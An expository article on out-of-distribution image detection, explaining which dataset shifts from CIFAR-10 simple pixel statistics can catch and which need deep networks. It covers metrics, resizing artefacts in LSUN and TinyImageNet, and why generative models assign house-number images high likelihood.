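# Easy and hard out-of-distribution images: which shifts simple statistics detect and which need deep networks

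## What makes an out-of-distribution image easy or hard to detect

An ordinary image classifier assigns every picture to one class from a fixed list, even when no class on the list is right. Out-of-distribution detection identifies pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on, so that a person or another system can handle them instead.

The usual small test case is CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. A classifier trained on its 50,000 training images will assign one of these ten labels even to a photographed house number, a square of random noise or a picture of a kangaroo, possibly with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed noise to a network trained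 on handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

Simple arithmetic on the pixel values detects the noise, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar in a photograph but not in noise. The house number has large flat areas in a few colours, which is also unusual for CIFAR-10. The kangaroo stands on grass under a sky, like the deer and horses in CIFAR-10, and little in its colour or contrast distinguishes it from them.

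### In-distribution, out-of-distribution and two kinds of shift

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source and the same classes as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source or from a class absent in training. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, formally defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region to which the ID distribution assigns almost none. It gives the example of a picture of a car shown to an animal classifier.

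A semantic shift is a change in what the image shows, such as a new class. A covariate shift is a change in how the image looks, such as a different style, resolution, noise level or scanner, while the classes stay the same. A kangaroo image from CIFAR-100 is close to a pure semantic shift from CIFAR-10, because CIFAR-100 has a hundred other classes but both datasets are subsets of the older Tiny Images collection. A pencil drawing of a dog is a covariate shift. A house number image differs from CIFAR-10 in both content and appearance, as do many commonly used OOD datasets.

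*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images that leaves the probability of each class given the image unchanged, and semantic shift as the reverse. Taken literally, this makes semantic shift undetectable, because a detector receives only the image, and no score can beat guessing if both sets have the same distribution of images. A survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), avoids this problem by noting that a shift in the labels also shifts the images. Photographs of kangaroos, for example, occupy a part of image space that CIFAR-10 leaves almost empty, although the difference doesn't show up in quantities like average colour.

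Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag an image for covariate shift alone. Zhang and colleagues consider a blurry dog ID because it is still a dog. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that a classifier should tolerate camera and compression artefacts, and that only semantic changes are worth flagging. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, uses a broader definition of OOD that includes dogs that look very different from the training dogs. The broader definition is convenient for studying detectors, because a score computed from pixels responds to a change of camera as readily as to a change of subject.

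### Scores, thresholds and what guessing achieves

A detector gives each image a numerical score and compares it with a threshold. Here, a higher score means a more anomalous image. An engineer can set the threshold using ID images alone, for instance at the value below which 95% of their scores fall. But measuring how well the detector works requires OOD images, and there are three common measures.

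AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD image gets a more anomalous score than a random ID image, so it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images. Lower is better. A detector that guesses gets 95%, because it accepts ID and OOD images at the same rate. Papers differ on which set they call positive. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, treats ID images as the positives, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. Swapping the sets leaves AUROC unchanged but can change FPR95.

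Average precision summarises a list of images sorted from most to least anomalous. As the threshold moves down the list, precision is the share of flagged images that really are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images flagged so far. Average precision adds up the precision at each step, weighted by the gain in recall:

average precision = Σₖ precisionₖ × (recallₖ − recallₖ₋₁)

Random guessing gives an average precision equal to the share of positives in the test set, so an average precision means little without that share. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against photographs of scenes. With the scenes as positives, the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision approximates, was 97%, while guessing would have given 67%. With the CIFAR-10 images as positives, the same scores gave an area of 89%, while guessing would have given 33%. The AUROC was 95%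 in both cases.

Ahmed and Courville report only average precision, arguing that real anomalies are rare and that AUROC does not account for this. If 100 of 10,000 images are OOD and the threshold accepts 95% of the ID images, the detector raises 495 false alarms. Even if it catches every OOD image, about five out of six alarms are false.

### Two detectors built on a trained classifier

Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning they compute a score from the outputs or internal features of a trained classifier. Adding one takes little compute because the classifier does not need to be retrained.

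Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the standard baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). A classifier's last layer produces one number z for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by dividing each exp(z) by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. MSP is the largest of these probabilities, and a low value suggests that the image is OOD. MSP can work even when the probabilities are poor measures of confidence. On Gaussian noise, the CIFAR-10 classifier's top probability averaged 77%, which is far too high for images that contain no object, but the AUROC was 97% because real CIFAR-10 images usually scored even higher.

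Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a score based on the features instead. Write f(x) for the vector of features that the network passes to its last layer. From the training images they compute the mean feature vector μ of each class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ that records how the features vary and correlate within classes. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an image to a class is

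(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

and the distance to the nearest class serves as the anomaly score. Dividing by the covariance means that a departure counts for more in a direction where the training images hardly vary than in one where they vary a lot.

Lee and colleagues compared MSP with the plain Mahalanobis score, using CIFAR-10 as ID data and the Street View House Numbers dataset (SVHN) as OOD. MSP had an AUROC of 89.88% and an FPR95 of 67.53%, so it misclassified about two in three house-number images as ID. The plain Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 93.92% and an FPR95 of 45.49%.

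The formula does not need a network. If we replace f(x) with an image's average red, green and blue values, and use one mean and one covariance for the whole training set, we get a detector with only nine learned numbers (three means, three variances and three covariances).

### Easy and hard

That colour detector uses a simple statistic, meaning a number or short vector computed directly from the pixels without a trained deep network. Other examples are a brightness histogram and the size of the compressed file. OOD images are easy to detect if a simple statistic, calibrated on ID data alone, separates them well from ID images. They are hard if simple statistics score near chance, so that detection depends on learned features. Ahmed and Courville consider noise, scenes and house numbers easy when CIFAR-10 is the training set, arguing that low-level image statistics are enough to distinguish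 them from CIFAR-10 images.

How easily an out-of-distribution image can be detected depends on the data the detector was calibrated on and the statistic it measures. An image of a house number is easy to detect if the detector was calibrated on CIFAR-10, but it is in-distribution if the detector was calibrated on house numbers. Uniform noise over the full range of pixel values averages to a mid-grey, close to the average of many photographs, so a detector that measures only mean brightness may miss it. A detector that measures the difference between adjacent pixels will detect it.

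The performance of deep detectors also depends on the pairing of ID and OOD data. Zhang and colleagues tested MSP on the same OOD datasets of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes with two different ID datasets. The average AUROC was 90.73% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and 77.76% with CIFAR-100.

Benchmark makers often label OOD datasets near or far according to how similar they judge them to be to the ID data. These labels overlap with hard and easy, and some authors use them interchangeably. *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (Jung, Dipnall and colleagues, 2024), for example, calls near-OOD detection synonymous with hard OOD detection. But the criteria for near and far vary. Jung and colleagues define near-OOD by the absence of covariate shift, and Valdenegro-Toro defines it by distance in a feature space. OpenOOD uses image content for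 CIFAR and the measured performance of detectors for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

Images labelled "far" in advance can be harder for a given detector than those labelled "near". OpenOOD's far group for CIFAR-100 consists of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. MSP scored lower on this group (77.76%) than on the near group (80.27%), while a Mahalanobis detector scored higher on the far group (69.39%) than on the near group (58.69%).

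### One statistic and two bell curves

How far apart must two sets of images lie before a statistic separates them? The simplest case has an exact answer. Let the statistic follow a normal distribution in both sets, with the same standard deviation, and let the OOD mean lie d standard deviations above the ID mean. Draw one image from each set. The difference between their values is again normal, with mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2, in units of the shared standard deviation. The OOD image has the higher value whenever this difference is positive, and so

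AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. FPR95 follows in the same way. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID images lies 1.645 standard deviations above their mean, and the share of OOD images below it is Φ(1.645 − d).

| Distance between means, d | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 93% |
| 1 | 76% | 74% |
| 2 | 92% | 36% |
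| 3 | 98% | 9% |

At d = 0.2, the two bell curves overlap almost entirely, and the statistic is nearly useless for judging single images. A researcher with thousands of images from each set could still show conclusively that the averages differ, so a statistically significant difference between two datasets is weak evidence that anyone can tell their images apart one by one. At d = 2, the usual threshold classifies most images correctly but still accepts more than a third of the OOD images.

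Real scores sometimes come close to this pattern. In *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), MSP averages an AUROC of 75.92% and an FPR95 of 74.24% on two datasets of new classes for an ImageNet classifier, almost exactly the row for d = 1. The house numbers do not fit the pattern. Lee and colleagues measured an AUROC of 89.88% for MSP, which would give an FPR95 of about 44% if the scores followed bell curves of equal width, but the measured FPR95 was 67.53%. At that AUROC, a random house number gets higher confidence than a random CIFAR-10 image only about one time in ten. Most of the house numbers that pass must therefore score in the lower part of the CIFAR-10 range, not far above the threshold, and how many pass cannot be determined from AUROC alone.

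A low AUROC shows only that a particular statistic does not separate the two sets of images, which may still be distinguishable. A statistic cannot add information to an image, and it may discard the information that distinguishes the sets. Mean brightness, for example, reduces the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) to one. Shuffling the pixels of every test photograph at random leaves the colour histograms unchanged, so a detector based on histograms scores 50%, although anyone can see which images are scrambled. Whether a shift counts as hard therefore depends on which statistics someone has tried.

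The same holds for a network's features, which are also functions of the pixels. Training rewards a classifier for keeping information that separates its own classes, and brightness or smoothness may help little in telling a cat from a dog. A deep detector can therefore miss an image that a crude pixel count would catch.

### Telling two datasets apart, and detecting the unfamiliar

A classifier trained on images from both the ID and OOD datasets may be able to tell which dataset a new image came from, but that doesn't mean a detector fitted to ID images alone will flag the OOD images.

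A network trained on two known datasets can very often tell which one a new image came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), networks trained on three large and varied collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, named the correct source for 84.7% of images held back from training, where guessing would give about 33%. All three collections hold general photographs from the web, and the result surprised the researchers. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) recounts how others have since used the test to measure bias in datasets, including datasets of brain scans.

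Success at separating two datasets after training on both is weak evidence about detection, because a detector doesn't know the OOD distribution in advance. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test for a fixed rate of one kind of error compares an image's probability density under the ID distribution with its density under the OOD distribution. Jung and colleagues start from this lemma and point out that the OOD density is unknown in practice. A deployed classifier may receive OOD images as different as a kangaroo and an X-ray.

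In one dimension, the AUROC is p = Φ(d/√2) if the engineer knows that OOD images have higher values. With ID data alone, the engineer doesn't know the direction, so the natural score is the distance from the ID mean in either direction. This lowers the AUROC to p² + (1 − p)², from 92% to 86% at d = 2 and from 76% to 64% at d = 1.

A detector fitted only to ID images loses more accuracy relative to a classifier trained on both ID and OOD images when the evidence is spread over many weak signals. Suppose 100 independent statistics each differ by 0.2 standard deviations between the two sets. The classifier can learn the direction of each difference and add them up. The sum separates the sets by 0.2 × √100 = 2 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 92%. The ID-only detector uses the same statistics but doesn't know the directions, so it has to add squared deviations, as the Mahalanobis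 distance does. This total is on average 4 higher for OOD images, but its standard deviation across images is about 14, so the AUROC is only about 58%.

One way to try to close the gap is to train the detector on some OOD images. Valdenegro-Toro expects a binary classifier trained to separate ID from OOD data to do very well on its training datasets but fail on others, because the possible OOD images are unlimited. He recommends this method only when the OOD data are well known in advance. A milder variant, Outlier Exposure, trains a classifier of the ID classes to assign them equal probability when shown images from an auxiliary collection. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, it nearly reaches the maximum score on the CIFAR-10 benchmarks but struggles on their larger ones. They attribute much of its success to overlap between the auxiliary images and the OOD test images, which they measured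 by distance in feature space.

Information about the test data can also leak into a detector's training or tuning unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues found that the OOD training classes in an earlier version of their benchmark overlapped with the OOD test classes, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. They also report that several earlier groups, including Lee and colleagues, tuned their detectors' settings on ID and OOD test samples. The plain Mahalanobis detector's AUROC of 93.92% on house numbers was obtained without added input noise or a weighted combination of layers. With both additions the AUROC rises to 99.14%, but the layer weights come from a logistic regression on validation samples, so the higher figure does not by itself show what a detector can achieve with ID data alone.

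## CIFAR-10: pixel colours separate other datasets but not new classes

To find out how easy the usual OOD datasets are, Ahmed and Courville built a detector that uses only pixel colours. It separated four of five standard datasets from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. When the OOD images came from a CIFAR-10 class left out of the training data, it did little better than guessing.

### The ODIN test suite

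Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, assembled the five datasets, along with two kinds of noise, to test a post-hoc detector called ODIN. The ID images are the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The OOD images, all 32 by 32 pixels, are:

- TinyImageNet: 10,000 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, in two versions. The "crop" version takes a random patch of each photograph, and the "resize" version shrinks the whole photograph.
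- LSUN: 10,000 photographs of ten kinds of scene, also in a crop and a resize version.
- iSUN: 8,925 photographs of scenes, shrunk to size.
- Noise: 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and 10,000 of uniform noise.

ODIN modifies MSP in two ways. It divides the classifier's outputs by a constant T, often 1,000, before applying the softmax function. It also changes every colour value by a tiny amount ε, in whichever direction raises the top probability. This tends to raise the probability more for ID images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between them. With a DenseNet, a type of deep network, trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on TinyImageNet (crop) and from 33.6% to 3.8% on LSUN (resize).

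Liang and colleagues also ran a harder test by splitting CIFAR-100 at random into 80 training classes and 20 OOD classes. For a DenseNet trained on the 80 classes, ODIN raised the AUROC only from 76.6% to 77.8% on the 20 OOD classes, but from 83.4% to 96.2% on TinyImageNet (crop). ODIN's gain was therefore much smaller when the OOD images came from the same collection as the training images.

### A detector made of 27 numbers

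Ahmed and Courville's baseline is a mixture of three Gaussians, fitted to pixel values one colour channel at a time. Their description is brief, but it most naturally means the following procedure:

1. Collect the red values of every pixel in the training images, and fit a weighted sum of three bell curves to them. Do the same for green and blue.
2. For a test image, find the probability density of each of its 3,072 colour values under the curves for that channel.
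3. Add up the logarithms of these densities. A low total means an anomalous image.

In symbols, the density of a value v in channel c, and the score of an image x, are

p_c(v) = w_c1 N(v; μ_c1, σ²_c1) + w_c2 N(v; μ_c2, σ²_c2) + w_c3 N(v; μ_c3, σ²_c3)

log p(x) = Σ_c Σᵢ log p_c(x_ic)

where N is the normal density, the three weights w add up to one, and i runs over the 1,024 pixels. Each channel needs three means, three variances and three weights, so the whole model consists of 27 numbers. Like a colour histogram, it takes no account of where a pixel is.

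To test detection of new classes, Ahmed and Courville held out one CIFAR-10 class as the anomaly and repeated this for all ten classes. The last column below gives the average precision of random guessing, assuming they used the full test sets and counted OOD images as positives.

| OOD images | Pixel mixture, average precision | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN (resize) | 99.77% | 50% |
| iSUN | 99.21% | 47% |
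| TinyImageNet (resize) | 99.03% | 50% |
| TinyImageNet (crop) | 96.84% | 50% |
| LSUN (crop) | 58.06% | 50% |
| One held-out CIFAR-10 class (mean of ten) | 11.17% | 10% |

Most of the OOD sets are as large as the CIFAR-10 test set, so half the images are positives. For iSUN, 8,925 of the 18,925 images are positives, or 47%. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images of each class, so a held-out class makes up 10% of it.

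OOD images make up a smaller share of the last test, which lowers average precision for any detector, but this explains only a small part of the drop. A detector that catches 90% of OOD images and wrongly flags 1% of ID images has a precision of 98.9% when half the images are OOD and 90.9% when a tenth are. Random ranking would score about 10%, so a score of 11.17% means the pixel mixture ranked the held-out images in nearly random order. Ahmed and Courville give only the mean over the ten classes, so some classes may have scored noticeably above 10% and others below.

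The exception among the other datasets is LSUN (crop), where the mixture scored only 58.06%. Ahmed and Courville looked at the images and found that most are patches of nearly uniform colour and texture, such as a piece of wall. They suspect that the mixture assigns such patches high likelihood because their colours lie well inside the range of CIFAR-10 colours. Thresholding the "energy" of an edge map, which is low when an image has few edges, worked much better, with an average precision of around 87.5%.

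That figure is slightly inflated, because Ahmed and Courville chose the statistic and the direction of the threshold after seeing the LSUN images. Still, the result shows that LSUN (crop) differs from CIFAR-10 in a way that can be detected without any knowledge of objects.

### Why the resized datasets are so easy

The pixel mixture detected the resized datasets most easily, which is odd because a shrunken photograph of a whole scene looks more like a CIFAR-10 image than a patch of wall does. Measurements by Liang and colleagues seemed to confirm this resemblance. They computed the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of images within each of two sets with their similarity across the sets. The cropped datasets were 0.41 and 0.43 away from CIFAR-100, while the resized ones were 0.09 to 0.12 away. Liang and colleagues concluded that the resized images are more similar to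 CIFAR images because they keep the overall pattern of a photograph.

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found the likely explanation in *CSI*. The resized LSUN and TinyImageNet files contain artificial noise, which they attribute to a faulty resizing procedure. They do not identify the exact fault, but a common one is to skip averaging. Shrinking a photograph from 256 to 32 pixels across replaces each block of 8 by 8 pixels with a single pixel. Good software averages the 64 pixels in the block. Copying one of them instead turns fine detail such as grass or gravel into speckle. For detail that varies independently from pixel to pixel, averaging makes the variance 64 times smaller.

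To show that the noise is enough for detection, Tack and colleagues measured smoothness. They add up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

TV(x) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², over all pairs of neighbours i and j

and use the distance from the average training image as the anomaly score:

s(x) = |TV(x) − mean TV of the training images|

This needs one number from the training data, and it flags images that are unusually smooth as well as images that are unusually rough.

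They then made corrected datasets, LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX), with PyTorch's standard resizing function. The table compares the smoothness score with two deep detectors from the same paper. One is MSP on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The other is a network trained without class labels to predict how far an image has been rotated. Poor predictions suggest that the image is OOD.

| OOD images (ID: CIFAR-10) | Smoothness, AUROC | MSP, AUROC | Rotation network, AUROC |
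|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN (resize) | 95.70% | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 90.53% | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| SVHN | 85.88% | 88.6% | 97.6% |
| LSUN (FIX) | 44.13% | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet (FIX) | 52.76% | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.14% | 85.8% | 79.0% |

On the faulty LSUN images, the smoothness score beat both networks. On the corrected ones it fell to 44.13%, so a typical LSUN (FIX) image is slightly closer to the average smoothness of CIFAR-10 than a typical CIFAR-10 test image is. MSP lost only about three points, so it cannot have relied much on the noise, while the rotation network lost more than eleven. The two networks were nearly equal on the faulty images, so testing on those alone would have missed MSP's lead of about ten points on the corrected ones.

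Tack and colleagues changed the source photographs as well as the resizing, so their correction does not fully isolate the effect of resizing. LSUN (FIX) takes 1,000 images from each of the ten scene classes in LSUN's training set, while the original used the test set. ImageNet (FIX) uses a 30-class subset of ImageNet, minus four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, while the original had 200 classes. The LSUN comparison is cleaner because both versions show the same kinds of scene. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) repeats the warning about resized LSUN.

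Smoothness does not fully explain Ahmed and Courville's result, because their mixture never compares neighbouring pixels. The same noise may push some pixels towards very dark or very bright values, to which a model of colours would assign low probability, but neither group tested this explanation.

Even correct resizing can leave traces. *What Are We Really Measuring?* finds that the three web collections that networks can tell apart so well differ in the resolution of their original photographs. Shrinking them all to one size leaves slightly different patterns in the pixels, depending on how large each photograph was. A network with only 7,000 parameters identified the source collection with 72.4% accuracy, while 20 human experts averaged 45.4% and guessing would give about 33%. When the researchers instead grouped the images by content, using features from a network they expected to be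 insensitive to such traces, the groups matched the collections at close to chance level. These results support Ahmed and Courville's worry that progress on such benchmarks may partly come from getting better at recognising how a dataset was made, though they do not show that a detector fitted to ID images alone would detect the traces.

### Leading digits as an anomaly score

Other simple statistics respond to other changes in appearance. One of the more unusual comes from O’Mahony, O’Sullivan and Nikolov (2024), in *On the detection of anomalous or out-of-distribution data in vision models*, who use Benford's law. The law describes the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers, such as the lengths of rivers. The digit d comes first with probability

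p(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. Pixel values themselves do not follow the law, but a transform of them roughly does. O’Mahony and colleagues convert an image to greyscale, cut it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a sum of waves of different frequencies. They count the first digits of the wave strengths and measure how far the counts depart from Benford's law, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The detector needs no training images at all.

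They tried it on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and on copies damaged by glass blur, reduced contrast, fog or Gaussian noise. Blur, reduced contrast and fog all raised the median divergence, and for blur and contrast it rose further as the damage got worse. Mild and moderate Gaussian noise did not raise it, possibly because the noise disturbs the distribution of wave strengths that makes the law hold. The smoothness score should detect such noise easily, since noise directly increases the differences between neighbouring pixels.

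O'Mahony and colleagues report medians rather than AUROC, so it is unclear how well the method would sort individual images. They recommend using it alongside other detectors, as a filter that needs little computation, and warn that it may not detect new classes.

### New classes are difficult for deep networks too

Deep networks detect held-out classes better than pixel colours do, but by a smaller margin than one would expect from the ODIN suite. Ahmed and Courville trained a large network on nine CIFAR-10 classes at a time and used MSP to detect the tenth. The average precision was 34.92%, compared with 11.17% for the pixel mixture and 10% for guessing. ODIN reached 36.63%. These networks classified the nine training classes with about 96% accuracy.

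The results varied a lot by class. Deer were the easiest for MSP, at 49.11%, and automobiles the hardest, at 14.13%. Automobiles were probably hard because the network had learned to recognise trucks and labelled many of the automobiles as trucks with high confidence.

Ahmed and Courville wanted tests closer to practical uses, such as noticing a new species in a wildlife survey or a new pathogen strain in a laboratory, where the unfamiliar class is often closely related to the familiar ones. They took five groups of related classes from ImageNet and again held out one class at a time. Each class has roughly 1,300 training images and 50 test images.

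| Group | Classes | Guessing | MSP, average precision | ODIN, average precision | Accuracy on familiar classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs (hounds) | 12 | 8.33% | 23.92% | 25.85% | 85.09% |
| Cars | 10 | 10.00% | 21.54% | 22.49% | 77.17% |
| Snakes | 9 | 11.11% | 18.62% | 19.18% | 69.74% |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.67% | 21.20% | 24.15% | 68.40% |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.67% | 42.56% | 44.59% | 88.23% |

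Scores for snakes and spiders are only a few points above guessing. For some classes the detectors did no better than guessing. With ambulances held out, ODIN scored 9.51%, just below the 10% that guessing gives. ODIN's lead over MSP is small throughout. Ahmed and Courville fixed ODIN's settings in advance, whereas Liang and colleagues had tuned them on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset. But even with tuning, ODIN gained little on the held-out CIFAR-100 classes.

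Low scores here partly reflect weak classifiers. The networks misclassified about three in ten of the familiar snakes and spiders, and a network that is often unsure about familiar images has less room to be more unsure about new ones. Ahmed and Courville do not report the pixel mixture on these groups, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the detection could come from colour alone. Colour may account for some of it, since they point out that race cars usually appear on race tracks and that people often hold ringneck snakes in their hands for the photograph. Holding out every class in turn makes the result less likely to depend on one such pattern.

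High accuracy on familiar classes does not guarantee good detection of new ones. When Ahmed and Courville trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with a random square near the centre blanked out, its accuracy rose from 96.03% to 96.27%, but its average precision on held-out classes went from 34.92% to 34.41%, a drop within the variation between runs. Training a network to predict rotations as well as classes improved both, to 96.83% and 40.22%. They take this as a sign that the rotation task makes the network learn more about the shape of objects. On the ImageNet groups, however, the gains from the rotation task were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

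### Whether a detector should flag a change in appearance

Besides objecting that the ODIN suite is easy, Ahmed and Courville argue that OOD detection makes sense only in relation to a task, because the task determines which changes matter. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should identify the bed wherever it stands. In their view, wanting the object recogniser to be less certain about a bed in a kitchen means wanting it to be biased. The same applies to a change of camera or file compression. A detector that responds to such changes would score well on the ODIN suite but raise false alarms in use.

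The main reply is that some changes in appearance destroy the information a classifier needs. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that a classifier may remain highly confident about an image that no longer contains enough evidence for any answer. Robustness cannot help in that case, so the detector should reject the image even though its true class is familiar. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* covers both cases by defining the detector's task as finding images that the classifier cannot generalise to, or that its users do not want it to generalise to.

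The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different degrees of change in mind. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) notes that many users would rather have a classifier that copes with mild covariate shift than one that only reports it. It adds that designers build networks to give the same answer when, for example, an object moves within the frame, so a detector that relies on those answers is poorly suited to noticing such changes. Detectors do confuse the two kinds of shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that seven of them rejected correctly classified images much more often after a change in appearance.

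*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes three ways researchers have handled covariate shift. Some count all shifted images as ID, some count them all as OOD, and some divide them. Averly and Chao, for example, divide them according to the classifier's own predictions, so a blurred dog may be acceptable for one classifier but not for another. This approach suits protecting a particular system. But *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) objects that it requires a robust trained classifier, so it doesn't help someone who mainly wants to know whether the images have changed.

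We can answer that last question with a pixel statistic, but the statistic doesn't reliably predict whether a classifier will fail. In O'Mahony and colleagues' experiment, mild and moderate Gaussian noise made AlexNet, an older network, less accurate without raising the median divergence from Benford's law.

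## House numbers and photographs: image complexity as a detector

Ahmed and Courville's pixel mixture gave a high likelihood to patches of bare wall, which look little like CIFAR-10 photographs. Deep generative models fail in a similar way on house numbers, even though they have millions of parameters and can produce realistic new images. The crudeness of the mixture, which is made of only 27 numbers, may therefore not fully explain its failure.

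A generative model learns a probability density p(x) over all possible images from unlabelled examples. Unfamiliar images should get a low density, which suggests using −log p(x) as an anomaly score. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow converts an image into an equally large array of noise through reversible steps, so the image's density can be computed exactly. The score is usually given in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of colour values in the image, so a lower figure means a more likely image.

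After training on CIFAR-10, Glow averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 on house numbers from SVHN. Over 3,072 colour values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number has a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same ordering with two other kinds of generative model. Models trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, also gave higher density to the handwritten digits of MNIST than to the clothing. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and stopping the training early would not help either.

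The failure occurs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers (SVHN) correctly gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, measured an AUROC of 8.8% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD, and 98.3% with the two exchanged. A random house number therefore had a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image in 91% of pairs under the first model and 98% under the second. Because house numbers usually get the higher likelihood whichever dataset the model was trained on, the 98.3% is weak evidence that the second model learned what house numbers look like.

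### How low variance raises likelihood

A model with one bell curve per colour value shows how this can happen. Suppose the model is a standard normal distribution in every dimension, which fits ID data with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density of a value v is −½ log(2π) − v²/2. Averaged over data with mean 0 and variance s², this becomes

average log density = −½ log(2π) − s²/2

OOD data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 have an average log density that is higher by (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375 nats per dimension (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference is 1,152 nats. The log-likelihoods of the ID images have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so practically every OOD image has a higher likelihood than every ID image.

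The model fits the ID data perfectly here, so better training would not help. The density is highest where every value is 0, but the region around that point is so small that ID images almost never fall in it. ID images lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 from that point, and the OOD images lie about half as far away. A typicality test, which flags unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones, could still catch the OOD images.

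For real images, Nalisnick and colleagues approximate the log density by a quadratic around the average image, and assume that both datasets share that average. The difference in mean log-likelihood between OOD and ID data is then roughly

½ Tr[H(Σ_OOD − Σ_ID)]

where H contains the second derivatives of the log density, the Σ are the covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. For a version of Glow that stretches every image by the same amount, this becomes

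(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

The α values depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the noise distribution. The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the differences between CIFAR-10's total pixel variance and SVHN's lower variance in the three colour channels. Since squares are never negative, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights are. As a check, Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the variance by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both datasets rose.

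Pixel variance explains the direction of the effect better than its size. SVHN's variance is 79% to 89% of CIFAR-10's, depending on the channel, so the value of 0.25 above exaggerates the difference. With realistic variances, a model of independent bell curves would give SVHN a log-likelihood only about 0.13 bits per dimension higher than CIFAR-10's, whereas the gap under Glow is 1.07.

### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

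Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the way neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced the effect to the building block of flows such as Glow, the coupling layer. It splits the values of an image into two sets, for example like the black and white squares of a chessboard. It leaves the first set x₁ alone and changes the second:

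y₂ = (x₂ + t(x₁)) × exp(s(x₁))

A small network computes s and t from the first set. The log-likelihood includes the sum of the s values, so training favours large ones. But a large s also magnifies x₂ + t, and large outputs are improbable under the noise distribution. With a large s, the outputs stay small only if −t accurately predicts x₂. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when its pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours.

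That ability carries over to other images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on clothing and found that its layers also predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. The s values were largest on backgrounds and other flat areas, which are common in images of house numbers.

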